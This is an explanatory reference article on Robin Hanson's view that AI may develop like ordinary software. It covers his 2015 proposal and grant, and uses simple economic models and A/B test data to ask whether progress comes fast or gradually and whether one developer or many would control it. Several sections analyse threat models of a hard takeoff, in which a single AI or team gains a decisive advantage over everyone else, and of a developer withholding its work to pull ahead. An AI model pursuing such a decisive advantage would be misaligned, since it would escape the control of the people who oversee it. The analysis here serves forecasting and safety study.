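# If AI develops like ordinary software: fast or gradual, one leader or many?

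## What would it mean for AI to develop like ordinary software?

For about seventy years, software has grown by accumulation. Programmers write a library or a compiler, others build on it, and most additions are small compared with what already exists. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software too, but forecasters disagree about whether systems that match human abilities will eventually arrive in the same gradual way or more abruptly, such as through a single discovery about how minds work. The answer affects how quickly an economy that runs mostly on AI would replace the present one, and whether a single company, government or machine would control it.

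In May 2015, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years writing AI software, proposed working out what would follow if human-level AI came mainly from the continued accumulation of software tools, and if the costs and values of those tools followed the same distribution as in past software. We call this the AI-as-software assumption. His proposal, "AI as Software Broad Analysis", survives in George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*. A software tool here is any software that people use to do a task or to build other software, such as a library, a compiler, an algorithm or a trained model.

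### The 2015 proposal

Hanson wrote the proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He first set out different ways to study the subject. A researcher can study the road to AI or the world after it arrives, and can predict outcomes or recommend choices. The researcher can also picture a "unipolar" world, in which one actor or tight coalition dominates, or a "multipolar" one, in which many independent actors control advanced AI. Human-level AI might come from emulations (computer copies of particular human brains), from a steady build-up of tools, or from a breakthrough in the architecture of minds. Hanson chose to predict outcomes in a multipolar world with AI built up from tools. He said this covered a fair share of the interesting futures, but did not claim it was the likeliest.

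Hanson had just finished the same kind of exercise for emulations, which became his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An economy of emulations would arrive suddenly, once the first complete ones worked, because a partial emulation is worth very little. Software that falls well short of human ability already earns money, so he expected the transition to AI-as-software to be smoother and easier to forecast, and he planned to spend more of his effort on it.

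Hanson's plan covered three years. In the first, he would collect existing models of software cost and productivity. Some would relate the cost of writing, testing and extending code, and of adapting it to new settings, to the range of tasks the program must handle, the number of earlier attempts at the same problem, and how much the program's surroundings vary. Others would cover how widely programmers and their tools differ in productivity. Where software had no model of its own, he would borrow one from a related industry. In the second year, he would describe a near-human-level AI system in the same parameters and estimate its cost and value. The third year was for talks, papers and perhaps a book.

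For the second year, Hanson wanted to apply the models especially to engineering more systems of the same kind. AI that writes AI software lowers the cost of the next tool. Most predictions of explosive progress depend on this feedback, so his framework allowed for it from the start. He did not promise much mathematics, because in his experience with emulations he had learned more, and faster, from broad qualitative exploration than from formal models.

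### Costs, values and lumps

In describing this assumption, Hanson specified "distributions of cost and value correlations" like those of past software. A joint distribution describes how often each combination of features occurs, which separate lists of costs and values don't show. Suppose two software industries each produce a hundred tools, with the same set of costs and the same set of values. In one industry, the valuable tools are the expensive ones, so the correlation, the degree to which cost and value rise and fall together, is high. In the other, cost and value are unrelated, so the correlation is zero. The correlation strongly affects who can get ahead, because a big advance needs a big budget when the correlation is high, but a small team with little money may make one when it is low.

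The scope of a tool or innovation is the range of tasks it improves. A better programming language has wider scope than a better spell-checker. Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large innovations instead of many small ones. Doubling a program's speed by replacing its central algorithm is lumpier progress than doubling it through a hundred small repairs.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson gives his plainest account of why he expects few lumps in AI progress. He said that in industry, in schooling and in what firms know, most of the value of tools comes from the many specific ones and relatively little from the most general. He said their sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which a tool ten times as large is rarer by a fixed factor. One of his examples was the speed and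 efficiency of the best locomotive since about 1800, which improved with some jumps, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total rise.

Whether a power law concentrates most of the value in a few tools, however, depends on how heavy its tail is, meaning how much of the total comes from rare, very large cases. In the simplest power law, the Pareto distribution, the top fraction *p* of cases holds a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the total, where α (greater than 1) measures how quickly large cases thin out. With α = 2, the most valuable 1% of tools hold 10% of all value, and Hanson is right that most of it lies elsewhere. With α = 1.1, the same 1% hold about 66%. Someone can therefore agree with Hanson that value follows a power law and still reject his conclusion, and only measuring real tools can settle the disagreement.

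Hanson's favourite measurement was citations, the number of times later papers refer to an earlier one. He told AI Impacts that citations have the same lumpiness in every academic field, including mathematics, and that the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small part of the total. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if citations are distributed the same way in mathematics and sociology, the pattern may reflect how academics give credit more than how ideas differ in power. Hanson also allowed that fields might differ in some more fundamental way that citations don't measure.

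### The grant, the challenge and the missing book

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of a collaboration between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded the project in June 2016. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) puts the grant at $277,435 over three years, including $12,910 added in July 2017 for the rising cost of releasing Hanson from teaching. Open Philanthropy wanted the data and a model that other people could follow in analysing other scenarios, though it did not think Hanson's scenario was necessarily the most likely one. Its main reservation was that, in hindsight, it might seem foreseeable that the scenario was very unlikely, for instance because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software.

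In *AI As Software Grant*, which announced the award, Hanson met that reservation by treating the assumption as a baseline. He meant to turn what software engineers know into "production functions", the formulas economists use to relate a product to its inputs. Standard economic models could then show what happens as such a software sector slowly grows until it has taken over the economy. Anyone who thought future software would be different could change the formulas and rerun the models. Some people believe that the software that finally does nearly all jobs better than humans will differ systematically from the software of the past seventy years. Hanson challenged them to state the difference clearly, in terms that a software engineer or an economist would recognise.

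Readers of Hanson's blog offered some answers at once. One pointed to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on very large data sets instead of from explicit instructions, and predicted that software would become harder to test and to reason about. Another came closer to what Hanson had asked for, with a cost curve that an economist could put straight into a production function. On this reader's assumptions, accuracy would rise with the logarithm of the amount of training data, while the cost of the data would rise in proportion to the amount. If going from one million examples to ten million improved accuracy by some amount, the next equal gain would require a hundred million examples, at about ten times the cost. A third reader said that software today counts as capital, like a printing press, whereas a full AI would be labour, so the models would need some way to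 handle software that is turning from one into the other.

The book never appeared. Hanson's university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists only *The Age of Em* and *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Simler. His longer publication list, with entries up to mid-2022, has no title on the economics of software. By April 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Robin Hanson*, he was working on his next book, about extraterrestrial civilisations. He still worked on related questions, publishing a statistical study of job automation with Keller Scholl in 2020 and discussing why large programs decay with age in an August 2025 podcast interview with Damien Filiatrault, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*. But there is no sign in print of the collected cost models, or of an AI system described in their terms. The project remains an argument spread over blog posts and interviews,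 and much of the measuring has yet to be done.

### Fast, slow, shared, concentrated

Hanson thinks AI could develop like ordinary software and still change the economy quickly, though people often assume such development would be slow. *AI Risk Again*, which he published in March 2023 after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, restates his position. If past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade, and will then double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years, growing a little under 5% a year. Doubling every three months would multiply it by sixteen each year. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of the transition, but he rejects the idea that one small venture would bring it about alone while the rest of the world stood still.

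Speed and concentration are therefore separate questions, and they give four combinations.

| | Many actors control advanced AI (multipolar) | One actor controls it (unipolar) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast**: the economy comes to double within months | Hanson's expectation: large parts of the world speed up together | Local takeoff ("foom"): one AI system or team outgrows the rest of the world |
| **Slow**: growth stays near its present pace | AI spreads as one more kind of software, from many suppliers | Gradual monopoly, as Marx and Engels predicted for capitalist industry |

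When Hanson argues that progress will be gradual, he means that it will come in small pieces from many places. He rejects the top right-hand cell of the table, where progress is fast and one developer leads, but he is not arguing for the bottom row, where progress is slow. Much writing on rapid AI progress is compatible with either cell of the top row. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months, but that alone doesn't determine how many developers would own the result.

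The bottom right-hand cell comes from Hanson's February 2019 blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?* Hanson recalls that Marx and Engels expected a main monopolist to take over each industry, and these giants then to merge into a few firms that ran everything. This could happen without a brilliant invention if large firms produce more cheaply than small ones. Hanson was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services from many suppliers. Drexler's critics replied that a single system doing a wide range of tasks might be more efficient than many narrow ones. Hanson distinguishes lumpy tasks from lumpy innovations. On tasks, he argues that firms tend to grow large only where they need tight coordination or cannot write workable contracts with outsiders, and that otherwise smaller is usually more efficient. He may be right, but this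 is an argument about how firms organise production, and evidence that most innovations are small does not support it.

When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question. In the 2019 interview, Hanson put it at least a century away and perhaps several, which now looks far too long. He reasoned that the remaining distance was very large and that progress is not lumpy, so no sudden leap would cover it. His estimate could be wrong because the distance was shorter than he thought, even if progress is as smooth as he said. The bad forecast therefore counts more against his sense of where the field stood in 2019 than against the assumption that AI develops like ordinary software.

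### From the firm to the nation

Hanson's blog post *How Different AGI Software?* gives the fullest argument that one developer is unlikely to get far ahead. He wrote it after a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and his former co-blogger. Yudkowsky had said that recent progress by Go-playing programs confirmed his prediction of a local takeoff. Hanson defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) in economic terms, as a software system with nearly human competence across almost the whole range of mental tasks that matter to an economy.

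He starts with single firms. A firm can often improve a product with a small team working in secret, and occasionally such a team transforms the product. But large gains are rare even within a firm. Most progress comes from many small improvements, which people find mostly through detailed practice, and abstract theory contributes only a small fraction.

Nations, he argues, grow much more steadily than firms, because each nation pools the work of so many firms that an innovation behind one product barely shows in national output. Nations also depend on sharing ideas. A firm can do well with a secret team, but a large nation would do itself great harm if it shut out ideas from abroad.

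Software, he continues, shows the same contrast. Small teams make narrow programs, while much larger teams make broadly capable ones such as operating systems, whose overall performance depends less on any particular innovation. Nearly all developers build with tools that others also use. AGI's range of abilities resembles a nation's much more than a product's. A Go program's abilities are as narrow as those of a typical software product, so a small team's sudden success at Go is roughly what the ordinary pattern allows. If the first human-level AGI fits the joint distribution of scope, cost, value, team size and sharing seen so far, a great many teams in many firms will build it, sharing widely as they go, and none will be very far ahead of the others.

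A nation's growth averages the growth of its firms, and how much steadier this makes it depends on how closely the firms' fortunes are correlated. If *n* firms of equal size each have an annual growth rate with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, then the growth of the whole group has standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Suppose σ is 20 percentage points and *n* is 10,000. If the firms' fortunes are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation for the group is only 0.2 points. If ρ is 0.25, it is 10 points, and adding more firms hardly reduces it. Averaging smooths out shocks to individual firms but not shocks that hit all of them together. Similarly, a software system with a thousand abilities improves steadily if each innovation helps a few of them, and in jumps if some innovations help all of them at once.

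The argument is most open to challenge here. Hanson establishes that AGI must have wide scope, but he also needs each innovation behind it to have narrow scope, and a wide system could in principle come from a few wide innovations. He recognizes this, and says the key claim of those who predict a local takeoff is that small, secretive teams can somehow produce innovations that are far more general and lumpy than past software would suggest, perhaps because the innovations rest more on mathematics and basic theory. Yudkowsky's objection is essentially that intelligence is a field where such innovations are possible.

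Hanson also said his view would change if a formal dataset of software projects and innovations showed that some subset of AI programs clearly had more scope, generality and lumpiness than the rest. Such a dataset would let people estimate the chance that a single small team ends up with a large share of the world's AI power, which he has never put at zero. A reader of the post offered a small example from a paper on the program that won a computer challenge at the board game Arimaa. The program had gained about 400 points in playing strength over a year. A couple of changes contributed around 80 points each, a few contributed 25 to 35, and the rest were small. These figures fit Hanson's description, since most of the gain came from the smaller changes, but two changes out of many still supplied about 40% of it. Two changes with that share of the progress would matter much more in a system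 of national scope than in a board game program.

In the 2015 George Mason University proposal, Hanson stipulates that no one actor dominates the making or fielding of AI software, just as he stipulates that tools accumulate. Nothing he derived about a multipolar world from that scenario could therefore count as evidence that the world will be multipolar. In the post, by contrast, he infers the absence of a dominant team from the joint distribution, so any doubt about the distribution is also a doubt about the conclusion. The conclusion could also be wrong even if the distribution holds. A thousand small innovations from a hundred firms might still end up in one company's product if customers or computing power flow to whoever is largest.

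### Modules, copying and trade

In April 2016, two months before the grant, Hanson explained his doubts about a sudden takeover to two of the funder's staff, Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger. Open Philanthropy's notes of that meeting, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), define the "hard takeoff" he doubted as one in which a single AI increases its abilities extremely quickly, for instance within weeks or days, and gains a decisive advantage over all other actors.

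His main reason for thinking this very unlikely is that the brain appears to consist of many modules with differing structures, and a single mental task may use many of them. The more modules a system has, the less the whole gains from improving any one. If their contributions simply add up, doubling the performance of one of two equal modules raises the total by half, while doubling that of one in a hundred raises it by 1%. Hanson thinks intelligence is fragmented much as the world economy is fragmented into industries. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but that advantage was small relative to the whole economy. He argued that, unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise, the past half-century of software should be the reference point for AI, including for how broad the effects of one insight are and how much advantage it gives the people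 who have it.

Karnofsky and Berger replied that a few insights would more plausibly allow an AI to *learn* very quickly how to improve in many areas than improve its performance in those areas directly. The finished system might then have thousands of specialised parts, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced them. This is a good reply because it accepts everything Hanson says about the brain's many modules, yet still allows a few insights to produce a large advance in the process that makes the modules. Hanson's comparison with firms is not an obvious rebuttal, since no firm has owned a method for generating industries.

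Hanson had a second argument, which does not depend on modules. An innovator gets a decisive advantage only if others can neither copy the innovation nor benefit from it through trade. For most of human history, they could do one or the other. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a significant lead, but then spread. Europeans in the Industrial Revolution were better than their contemporaries at producing innovations, but they needed to trade with peoples who were still better at other things. Hanson argues that this trade spread the innovations and kept Europe from gaining a decisive advantage. A hard takeoff therefore requires an AI that needs nobody else in any domain. In the 2023 restatement, he added that the leading venture would have to keep its key innovation from rivals for the whole explosive period, and that the new system would have to be extremely good at managing its own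 enormous internal coordination problems.

The historical record supports his view less clearly than he suggests. In 2023 he wrote that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably had a single underlying innovation, but that in all of them large parts of the relevant world rose together. Yet in 2016 he had cited early humans as a group that gained a decisive advantage over other species, which could neither copy human innovations nor trade for them. When AI Impacts asked him what made humans different, he answered that fairly modest improvements in speech and in watching and imitating others carried our ancestors past a threshold beyond which culture could accumulate. That supports his view on lumpiness, since no grand new brain architecture was necessary. But it weakens his case on concentration, because small improvements were enough for one species to leave behind all the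 others, which could not copy what it had.

So a lot depends on how fast rivals can copy, and this means speed and concentration are not fully independent. If two ventures grow at the same rate as the economy and one is six months ahead, the leader is about 2% larger when the economy doubles every fifteen years, but four times as large when it doubles every three months. Hanson's point that ventures are small compared with the world still holds for one that starts as a thousandth of the world economy and quadruples. But a developer that starts as a tenth of the economy would remain one among many only if the time rivals need to copy its work shrank about as fast as the doubling time.

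## How do the costs and values of tools set the pace of progress?

Hanson never put numbers to his assumption, but even a crude model shows that the correlation between cost and value strongly affects the pace of progress, and that a burst of progress can occur without a big invention. The illustrative model below is this reference's, not Hanson's, and uses round numbers to make the effects easy to see.

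### Bargains first

Suppose human-level AI consists of a fixed list of tools, each with a cost and a value. Both are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so most costs and values are small and a few are very large. The two logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ, and their correlation is ρ. Total value is the sum of the tools' values. Builders know every cost and value in advance and start with the tools that have the most value per unit of cost.

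If σ = 1.5, about two-thirds of tools have values within a factor of 4.5 of the median, and the most valuable 1% account for about 20% of all value.

To find how much value a given budget buys, look at the logarithm of each tool's value per cost. Across all tools it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s* = σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If we weight each tool by its cost, the curve keeps its width but its centre moves down by σ²(1 − ρ), because expensive tools tend to be worse bargains. If we weight each tool by its value, the centre moves up by the same amount. The cost-weighted and value-weighted curves therefore sit *s*² apart, which is *s* standard deviations. Building every tool above some cut-off uses up the part of the cost-weighted curve above that point and yields the matching part of the value-weighted curve. Hence:

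share of value = Φ(Φ⁻¹(share of cost) + σ√(2(1 − ρ)))

Here Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a normal distribution below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a fraction back to *z*. For the first 10% of cost, Φ⁻¹(10%) is −1.28. With ρ = 0, the added term is 2.12, so the sum is 0.84, and Φ(0.84) is 80%.

| Share of total cost spent | Value at ρ = 0 | Value at ρ = 0.5 | Value at ρ = 0.9 | Value at ρ = 1 |
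|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 42% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 80% | 59% | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 93% | 75% | 50% |

The columns differ because the number of tools that offer unusually good value for money differs. With ρ = 0, a tool one standard deviation better than the median in value for money returns about eight times as much per dollar as the median tool. With ρ = 0.9, it returns twice as much. With ρ = 1, every tool returns the same amount per dollar, so the order of building makes no difference.

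If cumulative spending rises tenfold every decade, or about 26% a year, until builders have paid for the whole list, the first three rows of the table are a decade apart. The fourth row comes about seven years after the third, and the list is complete three years later. With ρ = 0, the last decade brings only 20% of the value, because builders made the tools with the most value for their cost long before. With ρ = 0.9 it brings 73%, and with ρ = 1 it brings 90%. In the ρ = 1 case, AI goes from a tenth of its final value to all of it in ten years solely because spending grew tenfold, though an observer might well look for a breakthrough to explain the rise. If spending grew tenfold in two years instead, the same rise would take two years.

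The pace of progress therefore follows the pace of spending more closely when the correlation is high. When builders have spent a tenth of the total, a 1% rise in cumulative spending raises value by about 0.2% with ρ = 0, but by 0.7% with ρ = 0.9 and by 1% with ρ = 1.

Perfect foresight is the least believable assumption here. Suppose builders instead rank tools by a forecast whose correlation with true value for money (in logarithms) is τ, and whose errors are independent of a tool's cost and value. The term added inside Φ then shrinks from *s* to τ*s*. With ρ = 0 and τ = 0.5, the first 10% of spending buys 41% of the value instead of 80%. If builders choose at random, it buys 10% of the value, whatever ρ is. Progress can therefore look the same whether good ideas are expensive or builders don't know which ideas are good.

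### When every part has to work

The model also assumes that the values of separate tools add up, which is often false. A speech recogniser has some value without a spell-checker, but a self-driving car's vision software has almost none without software to steer. In *A Tangled Task Future*, Hanson calls such interdependent tasks "tangled", meaning that they sit in a dense network of other tasks and people must coordinate them closely.

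The standard economic treatment comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires *n* tasks, and the quality *q* of each is the fraction of the product's full value that survives it on average. Kremer multiplies the qualities together instead of adding them:

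expected output = *k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*

Here *k* is capital, α measures how much output depends on capital, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Quantity can't make up for poor quality, so in Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs don't replace one good one.

If a task needs 20 software tools and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the task succeeds 12% of the time. Raising each tool's reliability by a tenth, to 99%, raises the task's success rate nearly sevenfold, to 82%.

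How sudden this looks depends on how the tools improve. Suppose every tool's failure rate halves each year, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. The 20-tool task then succeeds 1% of the time, followed by 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. Going from 10% to 90% success takes about 4.4 halvings. A task with 200 tools needs nearly the same number but reaches each success rate about 3.3 years later, so adding tools delays the change without making it much faster. Steady improvement in the tools can make an unreliable task dependable in a few years, but not in a week unless failure rates halve within days.

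A version of the same arithmetic applies to language models, with steps in place of tools. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, and never corrects a mistake. The longest task it can complete with probability *s* (here a success rate, not the spread above) has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At even odds of success, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete 693. So a gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely change the score on a test of short questions, makes the longest task the model can complete about ten times longer.

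The experiment by Sinha and colleagues also shows where the formula fails. They gave models a small dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of that group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. A single change of method can therefore make every step more reliable at once, so failure rates need not halve smoothly as they do in the example above.

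### Many thresholds, one total

A good reply on Hanson's behalf is that an economy contains many tasks, and if each crosses its threshold at a different time, the total rises smoothly even though each part jumps.

Neural networks can behave this way. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 versions of one puzzle. In each version, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. How often each version came up followed a power law, so some were far more common than others. The networks learned each version abruptly once they had enough data or were large enough, starting with the common ones, but their average error fell along a smooth power law. In the underlying theory, after a network has learned *n* skills, the error still to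 be removed is proportional to *n*^(−α). With the experiment's α of 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about a quarter of that error.

The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues broke down the errors of the Pythia models, a family of language models of increasing size, and found that the models suddenly became able to predict some words at a particular size. On most words, though, the error fell in several stages, as expected if each prediction draws on many skills. More recent work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, which *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites, also found that the average had hidden breakthroughs on groups of examples. We therefore can't infer much about how each ability grew from a smooth average, or about how the whole system grew from a sudden gain in one ability.

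The reply fails when the thresholds are close together. A task that needs *n* tools reaches even odds of success when its tools fail about 0.69/*n* of the time, or about 3.5% in the 20-tool example. The thresholds for tasks that need between 10 and 10,000 tools span ten halvings, so if the failure rate halves every year, these tasks reach even odds over about a decade. If nearly all valuable tasks need between 20 and 40 tools, their thresholds lie within one halving of each other, and the whole economy changes about as fast as a single task.

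Thresholds can also coincide because many tasks need the same missing part. One critic whom Hanson quotes in his discussion of AI services suggested that many of them may need similar faculties. Hanson thinks that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much wider scope will need a lot more. He is probably right about the structure, but a system with a thousand distinct parts can still be unusable if one is missing. Overall progress is smoother when different tasks depend on different missing parts.

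Even when AI succeeds at scattered tasks, the benefits may come late. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that output can never exceed that of the scarcest task, however abundant the others become. In a simple case, total output is the reciprocal of the sum of the reciprocals of 20 tasks' outputs, and every task starts at the same level. Making ten tasks free and unlimited only doubles total output. Making 19 unlimited multiplies it by 20, and making the last one unlimited removes the limit altogether. If workers move from the automated tasks to those that remain, the gains are fourfold and 400-fold, but most of the gain still comes from the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

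### Jumps in use and jumps in output

Firms may adopt AI tools in sudden jumps even if the tools improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which a person must check the AI's output. If the AI performs several consecutive steps, a "chain", the person checks only the last. Checking a long chain therefore costs nearly the same as checking one step.

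In a simple example, a worker can do three neighbouring steps by hand in ten minutes each. Checking the AI's output takes 15 minutes, whether it does one step or all three, and after a failure the worker has to retry and check again. Nobody would use the AI for one step alone, since checking takes longer than doing the work. For all three, the expected time is 15/*q*³ minutes, where *q* is the AI's success rate on each step. That is less than the 30 minutes of manual work once *q* passes about 79%, so an improvement from 78% to 80% is enough to shift all three steps from the worker to the AI.

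The wave of automation would look sudden, but the firm saves no time at the moment it switches, because it switches exactly when the two methods take the same time. The savings build up afterwards, with the work taking about 21 minutes at *q* = 90% and 15.5 at 99%. Jones and Tonetti make the same point about whole industries. Automating a task produces no immediate growth, and the gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles when the tasks' qualities multiply together. Sudden adoption therefore isn't much of an argument against Hanson, whose claim is about the size of innovations and the value they bring.

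### Tools made from other tools

A fixed list of tools leaves out the fact that new software mostly combines old software. In Weitzman (1998), *Recombinant Growth*, new ideas come from recombining existing ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses plant varieties. The number of possible combinations grows very fast. If a cook can use or leave out each of twenty ingredients, there are about a million possible recipes, and every further ingredient doubles that number. But someone has to find out which recipes are good, and Weitzman concludes that this capacity to process ideas, not the supply of them, ultimately limits growth.

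*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives each recipe a random productivity and tracks the best one found so far. If productivities follow a Pareto distribution with exponent β, the best of *K* recipes grows as *K*^(1/β). With β = 2, trying ten times as many recipes makes the best about three times better. If the distribution has a thin tail, such as the exponential, the best grows only with the logarithm of *K*, so each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount. But if *K* grows as 2^*N*, where *N* is the number of ingredients, and *N* grows exponentially, even a thin tail produces steady exponential growth, so the economy can keep growing without giant ideas.

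A constant flow of large ideas is enough if the tails are Pareto, but if they are thin, the flow of small ideas has to keep rising. Jones finds that yearly counts of patents and academic papers have risen sharply. That favours Hanson's many small innovations, but only slightly, since patents and papers also multiply when the rewards for producing them change. It is also hard to believe that anybody evaluates all 2^*N* recipes, since with 100 ingredients the number has 31 digits. Weitzman's bottleneck would limit progress long before that, unless AI takes over the evaluating, which is one way that tools can improve toolmaking.

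A software tool's usefulness depends strongly on the other tools a developer has. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) examined 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools, along with collections of words and recipes. They defined a tool's usefulness as the number of products a developer can make with it but not without it. On average, when a developer's toolbox grows by a factor of *x*, a tool's usefulness in products of *m* components grows by a factor of *x*^(*m* − 1). Doubling the toolbox therefore doubles a tool's usefulness in two-part products and multiplies it by 16 in five-part ones. In the recipe data, a kitchen with all 381 ingredients can make 56,498 recipes, while one with a third of the ingredients can make only 597.

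This undermines the rule of building the best bargains first, because whether a tool is a bargain depends on the tools a developer already has. Fink and colleagues compared a short-sighted developer, who always picks the tool that is most useful now, with a far-sighted one, who picks the tool that will be most useful later. The short-sighted developer has more products at first, about ten times as many in software, but eventually falls behind. The number of products is a rough measure of value, since one product may be worth more than a thousand others. Still, the result suggests that a patient, well-funded developer could pull ahead without any unusual invention, by acquiring tools that become useful later.

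### The share of the largest tool

Whether one developer could get far ahead depends first on how much of the total value of all tools can come from a single tool. Suppose there are 10,000 tools whose values follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1.5. If the smallest is worth 1, the average is worth 3 and the total is about 30,000. The most valuable tool is typically worth about 590, or 2% of the total. In the lognormal model with σ = 1.5, its share would be about 1%.

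The largest tool's share of the total also shrinks as tools accumulate. With an exponent α of 1.5, it is about 9% for 100 tools and 0.2% for ten million. These results change when α is below 1, because the distribution then has no finite average. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) collects the relevant theorems. If the average is finite, the largest item's share goes to zero as the number of items grows. If α is below 1, the expected ratio of the total to the largest item levels off at 1/(1 − α) as items are added. The total is then on average only twice the largest item when α is 0.5, and five times when α is 0.8.

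So Hanson's conclusion depends on a fairly sharp condition, which real tools may or may not meet, and on what counts as one tool. If a thousand applications all run on one trained model and would stop working without it, treating them as a thousand independent draws makes the world look much more multipolar than it is.

### How long copying takes

A valuable tool gives its owner a lead only until others have it too. Suppose all developers together make progress at a steady rate, that one of them produces a fraction *f* of it, and that every innovation reaches the others after a delay *d*. Each developer then has its own work up to today and everyone else's up to a time *d* ago. Comparing a leader with a rival that produces a fraction *g*, the older work cancels out, leaving

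lead = (*f* − *g*) × *d*

If copying takes a year, a developer responsible for 30% of all progress is 2.4 months ahead of a rival responsible for 10%. Even a developer that invented everything would be only one year ahead. A 2.4-month lead makes a developer 15% more capable than its rival if capability doubles yearly, and more than five times as capable if it doubles monthly.

Large innovations add to this. If the 10,000 tools arrive over fifty years, a tool with 2% of the total value is worth one year of ordinary progress, and its owner leads by a year until rivals copy it. With a tail exponent of 0.5, the largest tool would be worth roughly 25 years of progress. An owner with that lead might use it to stop rivals from ever copying the tool.

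The cost of catching up also depends on ρ, the correlation between a tool's cost and its value. Suppose a latecomer can see which tools turned out well but has to build its own versions. A tenth of the full budget gets it 80% of the value if ρ = 0, but only 27% if ρ = 0.9. When cost and value are strongly correlated, publishing the ideas therefore does much less to help those who can't afford to build them.

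When a product works only if all its parts do, a small lead can briefly become a large one. Suppose two developers each need 20 tools, the tools' failure rates halve every year, and one developer is a year behind. When the leader's tools fail 5% of the time and the follower's 10%, the leader's product works 36% of the time and the follower's 12%. Three years later the figures are 88% and 78%, and most customers would hardly notice the difference. In Kremer's theory the gap lasts, because the best workers end up in the same firms and capital follows them. Copying such a firm's software does not break up its team. If capital receives a third of output, a firm whose workers are 10% better at each of 20 tasks produces about 17 times as much per worker, compared with less than seven times as much from the difference in quality alone.

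A developer that stops sharing its work can leave its rivals behind only if it keeps learning from them, or if its private tools are good enough at making further tools to greatly increase its share of the field's progress. Suppose ten developers each contribute a tenth of that progress and take a year to copy one another's work. If one stops sharing but keeps copying, after ten years it leads each rival by about 0.9 years' worth of the whole field's progress, and its lead grows by another 0.1 years' worth annually. If the other nine share only with one another, it has one year's worth after ten years, while each of them has 8.2.

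## What have real software tools cost, and what were they worth?

### Ideas tested on one search engine

Some of the best data on the value of small pieces of software come from Microsoft, which tests most proposed changes to its search engine, Bing, before adopting them. In these experiments, called A/B tests, one random group of users gets the changed version while another gets the current one, and engineers compare how the two groups behave.

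*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 Bing experiments with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most changes made almost no difference. Half of the measured effects lay within a band 0.036% wide, about the spread that chance alone would produce. The largest gain was 1.5%, and people in the business value a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

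Random error can make an idea look better than it is, so Azevedo and his co-authors treated each result as a true effect plus random error and estimated how quickly true effects become rarer as they get larger. For the success rate, the tail exponent was 1.15, low enough for a few very large effects to make up much of the total. Three other short-term measures had exponents between 0.84 and 1.32. Two long-term measures had much thinner tails, with exponents near 4, though engineers find it extremely hard to detect changes in them. A follow-up, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), uses an exponent of 1.31 for Bing and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

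*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), the final version of the Bing study, found that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to a passage quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*. Under a simple Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.31, the top 2% would produce only about 40% of the gains. Bing's gains were probably more concentrated than that because so many of its ideas do nothing or do harm. In the 2018 estimates, the average idea would have made the search engine slightly worse.

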